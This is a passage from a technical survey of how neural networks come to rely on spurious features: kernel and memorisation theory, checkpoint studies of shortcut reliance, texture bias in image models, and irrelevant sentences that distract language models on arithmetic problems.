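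Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenvalues for linear networks trained on clustered data. Suppose the cluster averages are at right angles to each other, cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, its average has length $\mu_k$, and the variance within every cluster is $\sigma^2$. The eigenvalue for that cluster's direction, and the size of the trained network's weight on it, are

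$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k\mu_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\mu_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\mu_k^2}.$$

For example, a dataset might have two large clusters, each with 45% of the examples, in which the animal has its usual border, and two small clusters, each with 5%, in which it doesn't. If every cluster's average has length 3 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the eigenvalues are 5.05 for the large clusters and 1.45 for the small ones, so the network learns the large ones about 3.5 times as fast. It also ends with a weight of 0.27 on each large cluster and 0.10 on each small one. A typical new example therefore scores 0.80 against a target of 1 if it comes from a large cluster, and 0.31 if it comes from a small one.

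If the variance is only 0.01, the final weights are nearly equal, at about 0.33. So the pattern learned faster keeps its advantage after training only when examples vary within each cluster. Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong output penalty, like the one used on the coloured digits, leads to the same balance of features as squared loss. That balance still favours the shortcut, so fading gradients under the usual classification loss cannot fully explain why networks prefer it.

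Lim and colleagues' evidence from practical networks is weaker. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the kernel of an image network matched a "shortcut label" better than the correct label. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was likely. In a cleaner test, on digits with a patch in one corner, enlarging the patch from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square made the kernel match the patch's label more closely. In the formulas, a longer cluster average always raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so how fast a network learns a feature only imperfectly predicts how much it finally relies on it.

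### First-layer weights and the average gradient

The kernel theory describes learning speed, but it often assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, studied how the weights themselves change. They propose that in a trained network $f$ with first-layer weights $W_1$,

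$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal entry for an input is the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to that input. The corresponding entry on the left-hand side is the sum of the squared first-layer weights on that input. The proposal therefore implies that inputs with more influence on the output have larger weights. This suggests a feedback loop in which a spurious feature that affects the output early in training gains weight, which increases its effect further.

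The two sides of the relation had a correlation above 0.97 in the first layer for four tasks on CelebA, and the median correlation was above 0.85 across 121 tabular datasets. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the relation only for special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time. In the tabular experiments, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing the two sides. The tabular results therefore describe the weights that training adds and leave out the random starting weights that can remain on constant inputs.

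The proposal helped researchers find shortcuts. A network trained to detect lipstick was 90.8% accurate, and its largest first-layer weights were on the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with one person's, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered accuracy by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. In another task, pictures of trucks had a small gold star in the corner and pictures of planes had a black one, and the network relied almost entirely on the star.

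Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the weights identify the inputs a network needs. For several CelebA tasks, they kept the 2% of pixel values (553 of 27,648) with the largest first-layer weights and set the rest to zero, which is equivalent to pruning 98% of the columns of the first-layer weight matrix. They then trained new networks from random weights, and accuracy consistently improved. Most of the inputs were therefore unnecessary for these tasks and probably made learning harder. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so this procedure would keep a useful shortcut like the eyes along with any core features.

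### How many spurious examples are enough

A spurious feature can influence a network even if very few training examples contain it. Yang and colleagues found that one to three images with a planted noise pattern, in a training set of 50,000 or more, could create a measurable association. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training images contained it.

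A linear model shows why so few can be enough. Suppose a pattern of strength $s$ appears in $k$ training examples, and the other features leave an error of $r$ on each of them. Training chooses the pattern's weight $w$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$, with the other weights fixed. Adding the pattern to a new image then changes the output by

$$r\,\frac{k s^2}{k s^2+\lambda}.$$

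If $\lambda = 10$ and $s^2 = 100$, a single example produces 91% of the largest possible change. If $s^2 = 1$, one example produces 9%, and reaching 91% takes 100 examples. The noise patterns that spread over the whole image had a large $s^2$, and networks generally learned them more readily than small patches. The formula also suggests that weight decay should weaken the association, since it raises $\lambda$. In the experiments, weight decay and random noise added to the inputs both did so, but neither removed the association completely.

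The planted patterns appeared in only one class, so no training example contradicted the association. Yang and colleagues also tried natural contexts, such as autumn scenery. They removed every training image with a given context except ten images of one kind of object. Those ten made up about 0.02% of the dataset. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that context for that kind of object.

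### Model size and memorisation

Larger networks can learn the core feature better, but they can also memorise more of the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where most blond people are women. They weighted examples from rare groups, such as blond men, more heavily in the loss so that every group counted equally.

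The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. The widest networks, which fitted every training image, misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs have an unusual border, and the animal is hard to make out in 200. A small network cannot memorise many examples, so if the 50 count heavily in the loss, relying on the border makes the loss high. A large network can fit every photograph, but it has to memorise about 50 if it relies on the border and about 200 if it relies on the animal. Training tends to produce the solution that needs less memorisation, which here is relying on the border.

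Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only if most examples followed the spurious correlation and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the groups were equally common, or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, the largest models did best.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, a reply by Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), studied ordinary training, without extra weight for rare groups. Across several image and language architectures, larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Larger pre-trained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group results at every size, and that larger networks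 did worse when rare groups were given more weight, since a large network can cancel out that weight by memorising. Yang and colleagues likewise found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare spurious patterns more easily.

### Networks that learn the core feature as well

A network can rely heavily on a spurious feature and still have learned the core one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks normally on Waterbirds, then removed the backgrounds from the test images. Worst-group accuracy was close to 94%, only slightly below that of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though a misleading background could outweigh the bird in their predictions.

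They also used pairs of stacked images, similar to the digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues. Even when a network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, a simple classifier could recover the core feature from its activations. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining only the last layer could bring out either the core or the spurious feature, which suggests that earlier layers had kept the two fairly separate. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The method helped mostly by giving existing features better weights in the last layer, rather than by learning better features.

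Differences in the data may explain why Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored complex features completely. In their main datasets the simple feature was right for every training example, so once a network had learned it, almost no error remained. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images have a mismatched background. A network that relies only on the background gets these wrong, and their gradients continue to favour features of the bird. But networks trained with a 95% linear feature did not learn the seven-slab features, even though their training data also contained exceptions.

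*Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes from its theory that ordinary training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. The Waterbirds dataset meets this condition because the bird nearly always determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time.

A network can learn two features equally well and still represent one more strongly than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks with separate outputs for an easy feature, the value of one bit, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Both outputs were perfectly accurate on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the networks' activations. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not close it. A feature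 that accounts for little of the variation in a network's activations may therefore still completely determine one of its outputs.

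## How reliance on a spurious feature changes across checkpoints

A trained network that relies on a spurious feature may have done so since its first few training steps, or it may have relied on the feature even more heavily earlier in training. Testing a series of checkpoints shows which happened and whether longer training is likely to reduce the reliance.

### Measuring reliance at each checkpoint

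The method repeats the paired-input test on every saved copy of the network:

1. Save a checkpoint before training starts, then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and later once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Much of the change can happen within the first epoch, and evenly spaced checkpoints may miss it.
2. Choose a fixed set of held-out inputs and make two edited copies of each. One copy changes only the spurious feature, and the other changes only the core feature.
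3. Run the same inputs through every checkpoint. Record how far each edit moves the network's raw score on average, along with the flip rate.
4. Repeat the training run with several random seeds and plot each run separately. If reliance drops suddenly at step 1,000 in one run and step 3,000 in another, their average shows a two-stage decline that happened in neither.

The raw effect of the spurious feature can mislead because outputs grow during training. A classifier that already gives the right answers can still lower its loss by making all its scores larger. Comparing the spurious effect $R_s$ with the core effect $R_c$ corrects for this:

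$$\text{spurious share} = \frac{R_s}{R_s + R_c}.$$

Suppose that early in training, swapping the border moves the score by 2 and swapping the animal moves it by 1. Later the effects are 4 and 8. Raw reliance on the border has doubled, but its share has fallen from two thirds to one third. If the two effects add, the early network labels a cat with a dog's border "dog", and the later one labels it "cat". The plot should also show both raw effects, because the share can fall when the spurious effect shrinks or when the core effect grows.

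*Complexity Matters* tracks two correlations at each checkpoint. The first is between the predicted class and each feature, on data where the core and spurious features agree only half the time, and it measures which features the network uses. The second, the "decoded" correlation, measures how well a retrained last layer can predict each feature. Like a probe score, it does not show whether the network uses that feature.

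### An early rise that researchers have proved

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how reliance on a spurious feature develops in a two-layer ReLU network with ordinary mini-batch training of both layers. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, each $1$ or $-1$. The label is $1$ if the first two bits differ and $-1$ if they match (the XOR rule). The third bit is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, called the minority. The other bits are random, and every training step uses new examples.

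The spurious bit predicts the label by itself, whereas the two core bits do so only in combination. In a simulation with 100 bits, 10% minority examples and 10 neurons, training went through three phases:

1. Phase Ia is very short. A neuron helps the network to follow the spurious bit only if its first-layer weight on that bit has the same sign as its output weight. Training quickly brings the two signs into agreement.
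2. In phase Ib, a larger output weight strengthens the push on the spurious weight, and the reverse, so the spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights can grow exponentially too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches the spurious bit on nearly every input.
3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority examples already have the right answer by a growing margin, so their gradients fade. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the core weights barely grow at all.

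An approximate equation for phase II shows when the growth stops. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average size of the score that the spurious bit produces, and let $\psi(\bar\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\bar\gamma})$ be the corresponding probability. Apart from constant factors, each step changes a neuron's spurious weight by

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\,\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is zero when the network's confidence in the spurious bit equals the bit's actual reliability. With 10% minority examples, this happens at a confidence of 90%, or a score of about 2.2. As the minority share approaches zero, the stopping point moves off to infinity and the spurious weight keeps growing.

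LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that as $d$ increases, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples. This holds at a point in training when a similar network would have learned XOR if there were no spurious correlation. The theorem does not cover training that continues much longer. It also assumes that the minority share shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$, so it does not apply if that share stays at 10% as $d$ grows.

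### When the core feature catches up

The evidence is preliminary but more encouraging when the minority share stays constant. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger minority shares, the spurious weights rose exponentially and then fell. Several neurons began to learn the XOR rule at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons still responded to the spurious bit, while others specialised in the core bits.

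Gradient starvation slows learning of the core feature more when the spurious feature is more reliable. Suppose a network has learned to predict the label with 90% confidence from a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time. Its error is then 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the feature is right and 0.9 on the other 10%. The average error is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, compared with 0.5 before training, so the core feature's gradient is 36% of its original size. *Complexity Matters* derives the general factor, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples on which the spurious feature is right. The factor falls to 4% when the feature is right 99% of the time.

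LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the core feature takes to overtake the spurious one in an idealised network with a single neuron. If the core weight starts at 0.001, their formula implies that cutting the minority share from 10% to 1% makes this time about 4.6 times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it about 31 times as long. A training run of fixed length may therefore end before the core feature overtakes the spurious one.

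The timing also depends on how complex the two features are. *Complexity Matters* used strings of bits in which the core and spurious features were separate rules of adjustable complexity, such as the product of several bits. Simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature delayed it noticeably. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually fitted the core rule perfectly even when the spurious feature matched the answer 99% of the time.

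In the same experiments, whether the network learned the spurious feature before the core feature depended on the type of rule. With products of bits, the network first followed the spurious feature almost completely and learned the core feature much later. With "staircase" rules, in which learning a simple part of the rule makes the next part easier, it learned both features at the same time. Looking for a sharp switch from one feature to the other could therefore miss a gradual change.

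A purely linear model can also rise and then decline. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, studied inputs that formed two clusters. Knowing the cluster was enough to classify 90% of examples correctly, while a separate linear rule was always right. The model's weights first pointed along the line between the clusters, then turned almost completely towards the correct rule. These two changes happened on very different timescales,

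$$\frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\eta\Delta},$$

where $v$ measures the squared distance of the clusters from the centre and $\Delta$ is the variance within each. With the values in their example ($\eta=0.5$, $v=16$, $\Delta=0.1$) and 1,000 inputs, the model needs roughly 120 examples to pick up the cluster and 20,000 to learn the rule. As with uninformative inputs, gradient descent changes weights faster along directions in which the data vary more.

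Jain and colleagues observed related reversals on real images, using a network with one hidden layer. They divided handwritten digits into two groups, one bright but rare and the other dim but common, and trained the network to detect rotated digits. It did better on the bright group at first and on the common group later. These results support the idea that the features a network relies on can change during training, but the experiments compared performance on groups of images and did not measure reliance on a spurious feature.

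### Why the decline is usually only partial

*Complexity Matters* found that when the spurious feature predicted the correct label about 90% of the time, the network kept it long after learning the core feature. The decoded correlation and the weights of the neurons that carried the feature both stayed high, even with regularisation. When the spurious feature was right only about 60% of the time, both measures declined as the network learned the core feature.

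The loss itself explains some of this persistence. Suppose the network's score is $\gamma_c$ times the core feature plus $\gamma_s$ times the spurious one, with both features coded as $1$ or $-1$. If the spurious feature is right 90% of the time, the average logistic loss is

$$0.9\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big)+0.1\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

For each value of $\gamma_c$, the table gives the $\gamma_s$ that minimises this loss.

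| Core strength $\gamma_c$ | Best spurious strength $\gamma_s$ | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 39% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 18% |
| Very large | 1.10 | Near 0% |

As long as the network is not completely certain of the answer, using the spurious feature lowers its average loss, because greater confidence on majority examples reduces the loss more than the minority examples increase it. At $\gamma_c=2$ the network classifies both groups correctly, but it gives the right label a probability of 96% for majority examples and only 67% for minority ones. The flip rate would therefore be zero, even though the feature has a large effect on the score.

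*Complexity Matters* states that the best spurious strength goes to zero as the core strength grows without limit. But when the spurious feature is right 90% of the time, the loss formula gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 1.10. The spurious strength therefore only halves, from about 2.20, although its share of the total strength goes to zero. It also halves when the spurious feature is right 60% of the time, but from a smaller starting value, 0.41, to 0.20.

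### Separating majority and minority examples early

If a network relies mostly on the spurious feature at first, its early outputs can reveal which training examples are exceptions. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved this for a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps. During this period, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate proportional to

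$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\ \text{ for the core feature}, \qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\ \text{ for the spurious feature}.$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the length of a feature's pattern in the input, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in this class and in the other class.

If 475 of 500 cats and 25 of 500 dogs have red borders, the fractions are 0.5 for the animal and 0.45 for the border. If the border pattern is also twice as long as the animal pattern, the animal and border contributions are in the ratio 0.5 to 1.8. A cat then scores 2.3 in these units with a red border and $-1.3$ with a grey one. Sorting the cats by score therefore separates out the grey-bordered ones without labels for border colour.

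In an experiment with coloured digits, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour up to epoch 2. A clustering procedure could separate the usual colours from the unusual ones using only the output. Results on the Waterbirds dataset were similar.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also analyzed a slightly later point in training, once the nearly linear model has settled. If the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one, and minority examples make up a vanishing share of the data, the core feature contributes very little to the output for majority examples. Its contribution is at most about $\sqrt2$ times the ratio of the spurious feature's noise level to the core feature's, each measured relative to the feature's length. With a ratio of 0.1, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14, compared with a target score of 1. The result describes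 early training, so it does not imply that the network will always ignore the core feature.

Early separation is less reliable when the two features are about equally hard to learn. *Complexity Matters* tested two methods that use an early network to guess which examples are exceptions. On the staircase task and on a difficult image task, the overlap between the guessed and true minority groups never reached half of their combined size. The methods worked much better on data with a very simple spurious feature, which the usual benchmarks tend to have. (Several remedies depend on this kind of early guess.)

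### Prediction depth as an early warning

Another early sign is the number of layers that a network needs to classify an example. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) measures this with prediction depth, which Baldock and co-authors introduced in 2021. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the example's label from the training examples with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which these predictions no longer change. A feature that the first few layers can detect gives examples a low depth.

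Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, in a different position for each class. The mean prediction depth fell from about 5 to 1. The network trained on the patched images was only about 8% accurate on the original images, compared with 98% for a network trained without patches.

In a further experiment, they stacked a spurious picture above a core one. When the core picture showed clothing and the spurious one showed a handwritten digit, which had a lower depth, blanking out the digit reduced accuracy to 51%, close to guessing. When the spurious pictures were instead photographs of planes and cars, which had a higher depth than the clothing, blanking them out left accuracy at 99%. Validation accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

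The more realistic test used a network trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a tube called a chest drain, so an X-ray that shows a drain usually comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. After one epoch, many examples already had a prediction depth of 4 or 40 in a network with over 100 layers. The peaks at these two depths stayed about the same size throughout training, while a peak at layer 88 kept growing as the network learned harder examples.

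Heat maps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The finished network's ROC-AUC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) reports a similar early sign in a text classifier, where the importance of a planted word peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high.

A peak in the early layers shows only that some examples are easy. That is suspicious if experts find the task difficult, but the peak could also come from a core feature. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) followed 10,000 features of an ImageNet network through 90 epochs. Simple features, such as detectors for grass and sky colours, dominated early in training, and more complex ones appeared gradually. But the features that mattered most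 to the network's decisions also became readable at earlier layers as training continued. An early-layer peak late in training may therefore reflect a useful feature that the network has learned to compute more directly.

The lack of an early peak does not rule out reliance on a spurious feature either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that the harm from shortcuts was spread across all layers. Shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers by losing the core feature, but the pattern varied greatly between datasets and architectures. Prediction depth is best used to choose which checkpoints and examples to test with paired inputs.

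### How memorised exceptions hide reliance

Large networks often memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, which can raise their training accuracy on minority examples even though they have not learned the core feature. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect by training the same kind of model on data with and without details specific to each example. The core feature fully determined the label in both cases. The spurious feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature, so the model learned it first.

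When the inputs contained no example-specific details, the model could fit the exceptions only by using the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly. With random noise added to each input, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It fitted every training example but still relied on the spurious feature.

A simple calculation shows why memorising can be the easier solution. Suppose a linear model must score at least 1 in the correct direction on every training example, and weight decay favours the smallest sum of squared weights. The core feature is $1$ or $-1$, and the spurious feature is $5$ or $-5$. Without noise, the best solution puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature.

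If every example now has 1,000 noise values with a standard deviation of 1, adding a small multiple of one example's noise to the weights can raise that example's score by 2. This adds only $2^2/1000=0.004$ to the squared norm of the weights. A spurious weight of 0.2 adds 0.04 and fits the majority, and memorising 50 exceptions adds another 0.2. The total of 0.24 is well below the squared norm of 1 needed to use the core feature alone.

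The smallest-norm solution combines the two, but the spurious feature contributes about 80% of its score for majority examples. It fits the 50 training exceptions but misclassifies about 95% of new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues proved a stronger result for a linear model with many noise inputs and a sufficiently large spurious feature. As the dataset grows, training accuracy becomes perfect, while predictions on new examples depend entirely on the spurious feature.

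Real networks show a milder version of this gap. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained an image network on Waterbirds and compared its accuracy on training and test images. For landbirds on water, accuracy was 47.8% on training images and 35.7% on test images. For waterbirds on land, it was 69.6% and 57.0%. For birds on their usual backgrounds, the difference was less than 1.5 percentage points.

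To locate the memorised examples, You and colleagues removed up to three channels with large weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups but by little more than 2 in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups was relatively stable, which suggests that the channels helped with particular training images rather than with the birds in general. However, the network may already have been less certain about minority examples, in which case any disturbance would change more of their predictions.

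*FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar experiment on CelebA. For each of 100 minority training examples, the researchers removed the neurons most responsible for its correct prediction. In about 75% of cases, this improved worst-group accuracy on the test set. Memorisation can therefore lower worst-group accuracy as well as hide the network's reliance on the spurious feature.

The learning rate may affect whether a network memorises its exceptions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) followed individual neurons in a network trained on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, a neuron's use of colour built up until a single large update reset it. The paper presumes that misclassified digits with unusual colours caused these updates.

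These results are why the checkpoint test uses held-out inputs. Worst-group accuracy on the *training* set would rise in the same way whether the network was learning the core feature or memorising the exceptions.

### Three paths in image networks

The experiments so far suggest that changes in a network's reliance on a spurious feature depend mainly on how the network can handle training examples that are exceptions to the spurious correlation, and on whether the data change during training.

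| Path of reliance | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Early rise, then plateau | The data contain few exceptions, or the network can memorise them, or training stops early |
| Rise, then partial decline | The data contain enough exceptions, the network cannot easily memorise them, and training continues for long enough |
| Late rise | The feature starts to predict the label only later, for instance during fine-tuning |

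Recent checkpoint studies on real images include examples of all three, although most measure a preference for texture over shape. The usual test shows a network a picture with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and records whether the network classifies it by shape or by texture.

In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues tested an open version of CLIP at checkpoints from epoch 0 to epoch 65. The model's texture bias was strong early in training and then declined steadily, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs kept rising. Its sensitivity to random noise in the images also peaked early and then fell.

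In contrast, an ordinary image network in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) favoured texture at a steady level throughout training, choosing shape only about 43% of the time. When the researchers altered the training images to imitate how human vision develops from infancy, the network acquired a strong preference for shape within about ten epochs and kept it. The early images seem to matter, but the difference from CLIP could have many causes, since the models differed in architecture, data and training objective.

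The texture test forces a choice between shape and texture, so a falling preference for texture could mean that the network uses texture less or only that it uses shape more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour separately and measured the loss of accuracy. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to the usual conclusion from images whose shape and texture conflict. The CLIP curve therefore doesn't directly measure reliance on texture, which would require repeating the experiment with each feature removed separately. Texture can also help to identify a real object, so it is not always irrelevant.

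Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, produced a late rise in reliance on a clearly spurious texture. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and, in the first stage of training, controlled how often the texture matched the object's class. They then continued training on data in which the texture strongly predicted the class. At several checkpoints, they tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class. The table gives the share of these images that the networks assigned to the texture's class, averaged over two kinds of network and three seeds.

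| Texture matched the class in the first stage | Before the second stage | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |

Networks that had first learned to ignore the texture almost entirely stopped ignoring it within a single epoch. Their accuracy on the conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and by the end of training it was zero. The results of a reliance test on a pre-trained network can therefore be outdated as soon as someone fine-tunes the network on data with a new shortcut.

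The speed of this change probably depends on how well the network has already learned the core feature. These networks had learned little about the objects, since an accuracy of 30.5% with ten classes is better than guessing but still poor. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the texture matched the class 25% of the time in the first stage, and a small convolutional network still classified 63.3% of the conflicting images correctly after one epoch of the second stage.

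## Irrelevant text in language model prompts

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. People give it a task in a written prompt, which often contains details the task does not need. Researchers measure reliance on these details with paired inputs, as they do for images, but irrelevant details are harder to identify in text.

### What counts as irrelevant in text

An irrelevant feature of a prompt might be an extra sentence or a person's name in an arithmetic problem, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, a hint about the answer the user wants, or the prompt's formatting. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the letter case or separators in a prompt drastically changed models' answers.

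Swapping one name for another in a prompt is much like repainting the border of an animal photograph, because the correct answer stays the same. Adding a sentence, however, can change the correct answer. In ordinary conversation people mention what they think matters, so a reader may reasonably take an extra detail as a sign of what the question means.

Text that a question does not need can also improve the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top continuations included "love" and "football", but they shifted to words such as "Spanish" when a statement about Russia's main language came first. The statement showed what kind of answer the sentence called for, although it did not contain the answer itself. Because a change in output is not always a fault, a tester also has to check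 whether the answer got worse.

### Arithmetic problems with one extra sentence

The standard test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without irrelevant text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which does not affect the correct answer of 24.

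Most of the tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example leads the model to write out its steps. The extra sentence cut accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was unrelated. The sentence was also more distracting when it mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem. The size of the number in it mattered less.

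Shi and colleagues tested each problem with about 40 different irrelevant sentences. The model solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This measure is strict, since a model that failed on a random 1% of versions would solve all 40 versions of only 67% of the problems. But the result shows that solving a problem with one irrelevant sentence is weak evidence that the model will solve it with another.

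The model made some of its errors without using the irrelevant number. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. The model used the 10 in its calculation with one prompting method, but with chain-of-thought prompting it left the 10 out and still gave $96 instead of $48. Searching a model's working for the distractor's number would miss this kind of reliance.

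Part of the fall in accuracy may come from changing the problems' wording at all, rather than from the distractors. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and chain-of-thought accuracy before this selection was only about 60%. The model probably solved some of the selected problems by a narrow margin, and any change in wording might have made it fail a few of those. Testing it on reworded problems without distractors would show how many.

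Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, so the model could disregard some of the distractors when told they might be there.

### The no-op clauses of GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed automatically. Changing only the names left accuracy close to its original level. Changing the numbers lowered it more, but numbers are core features because they determine the answer.

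Długosz and colleagues later reanalysed how changing the names and numbers in the problems affected 20 open models. They used a statistical model that allowed some templates to be harder than others, and found a significant change in accuracy for only 8 models. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of these significant changes. The evidence that models depend on the familiar wording of these problems is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

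That reanalysis did not cover the best-known part of *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added "no-op" clauses to math problems. These clauses seem relevant but should not affect the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

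| Model | Without clause | With clause | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 78% |
| Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.5 | 43% |

Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, did not restore the accuracy of the stronger models tested this way. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They also suggested that the training problems contained only necessary information. If so, the absence of distractors was nearly constant in those problems, and adding one resembles a range-shift test.

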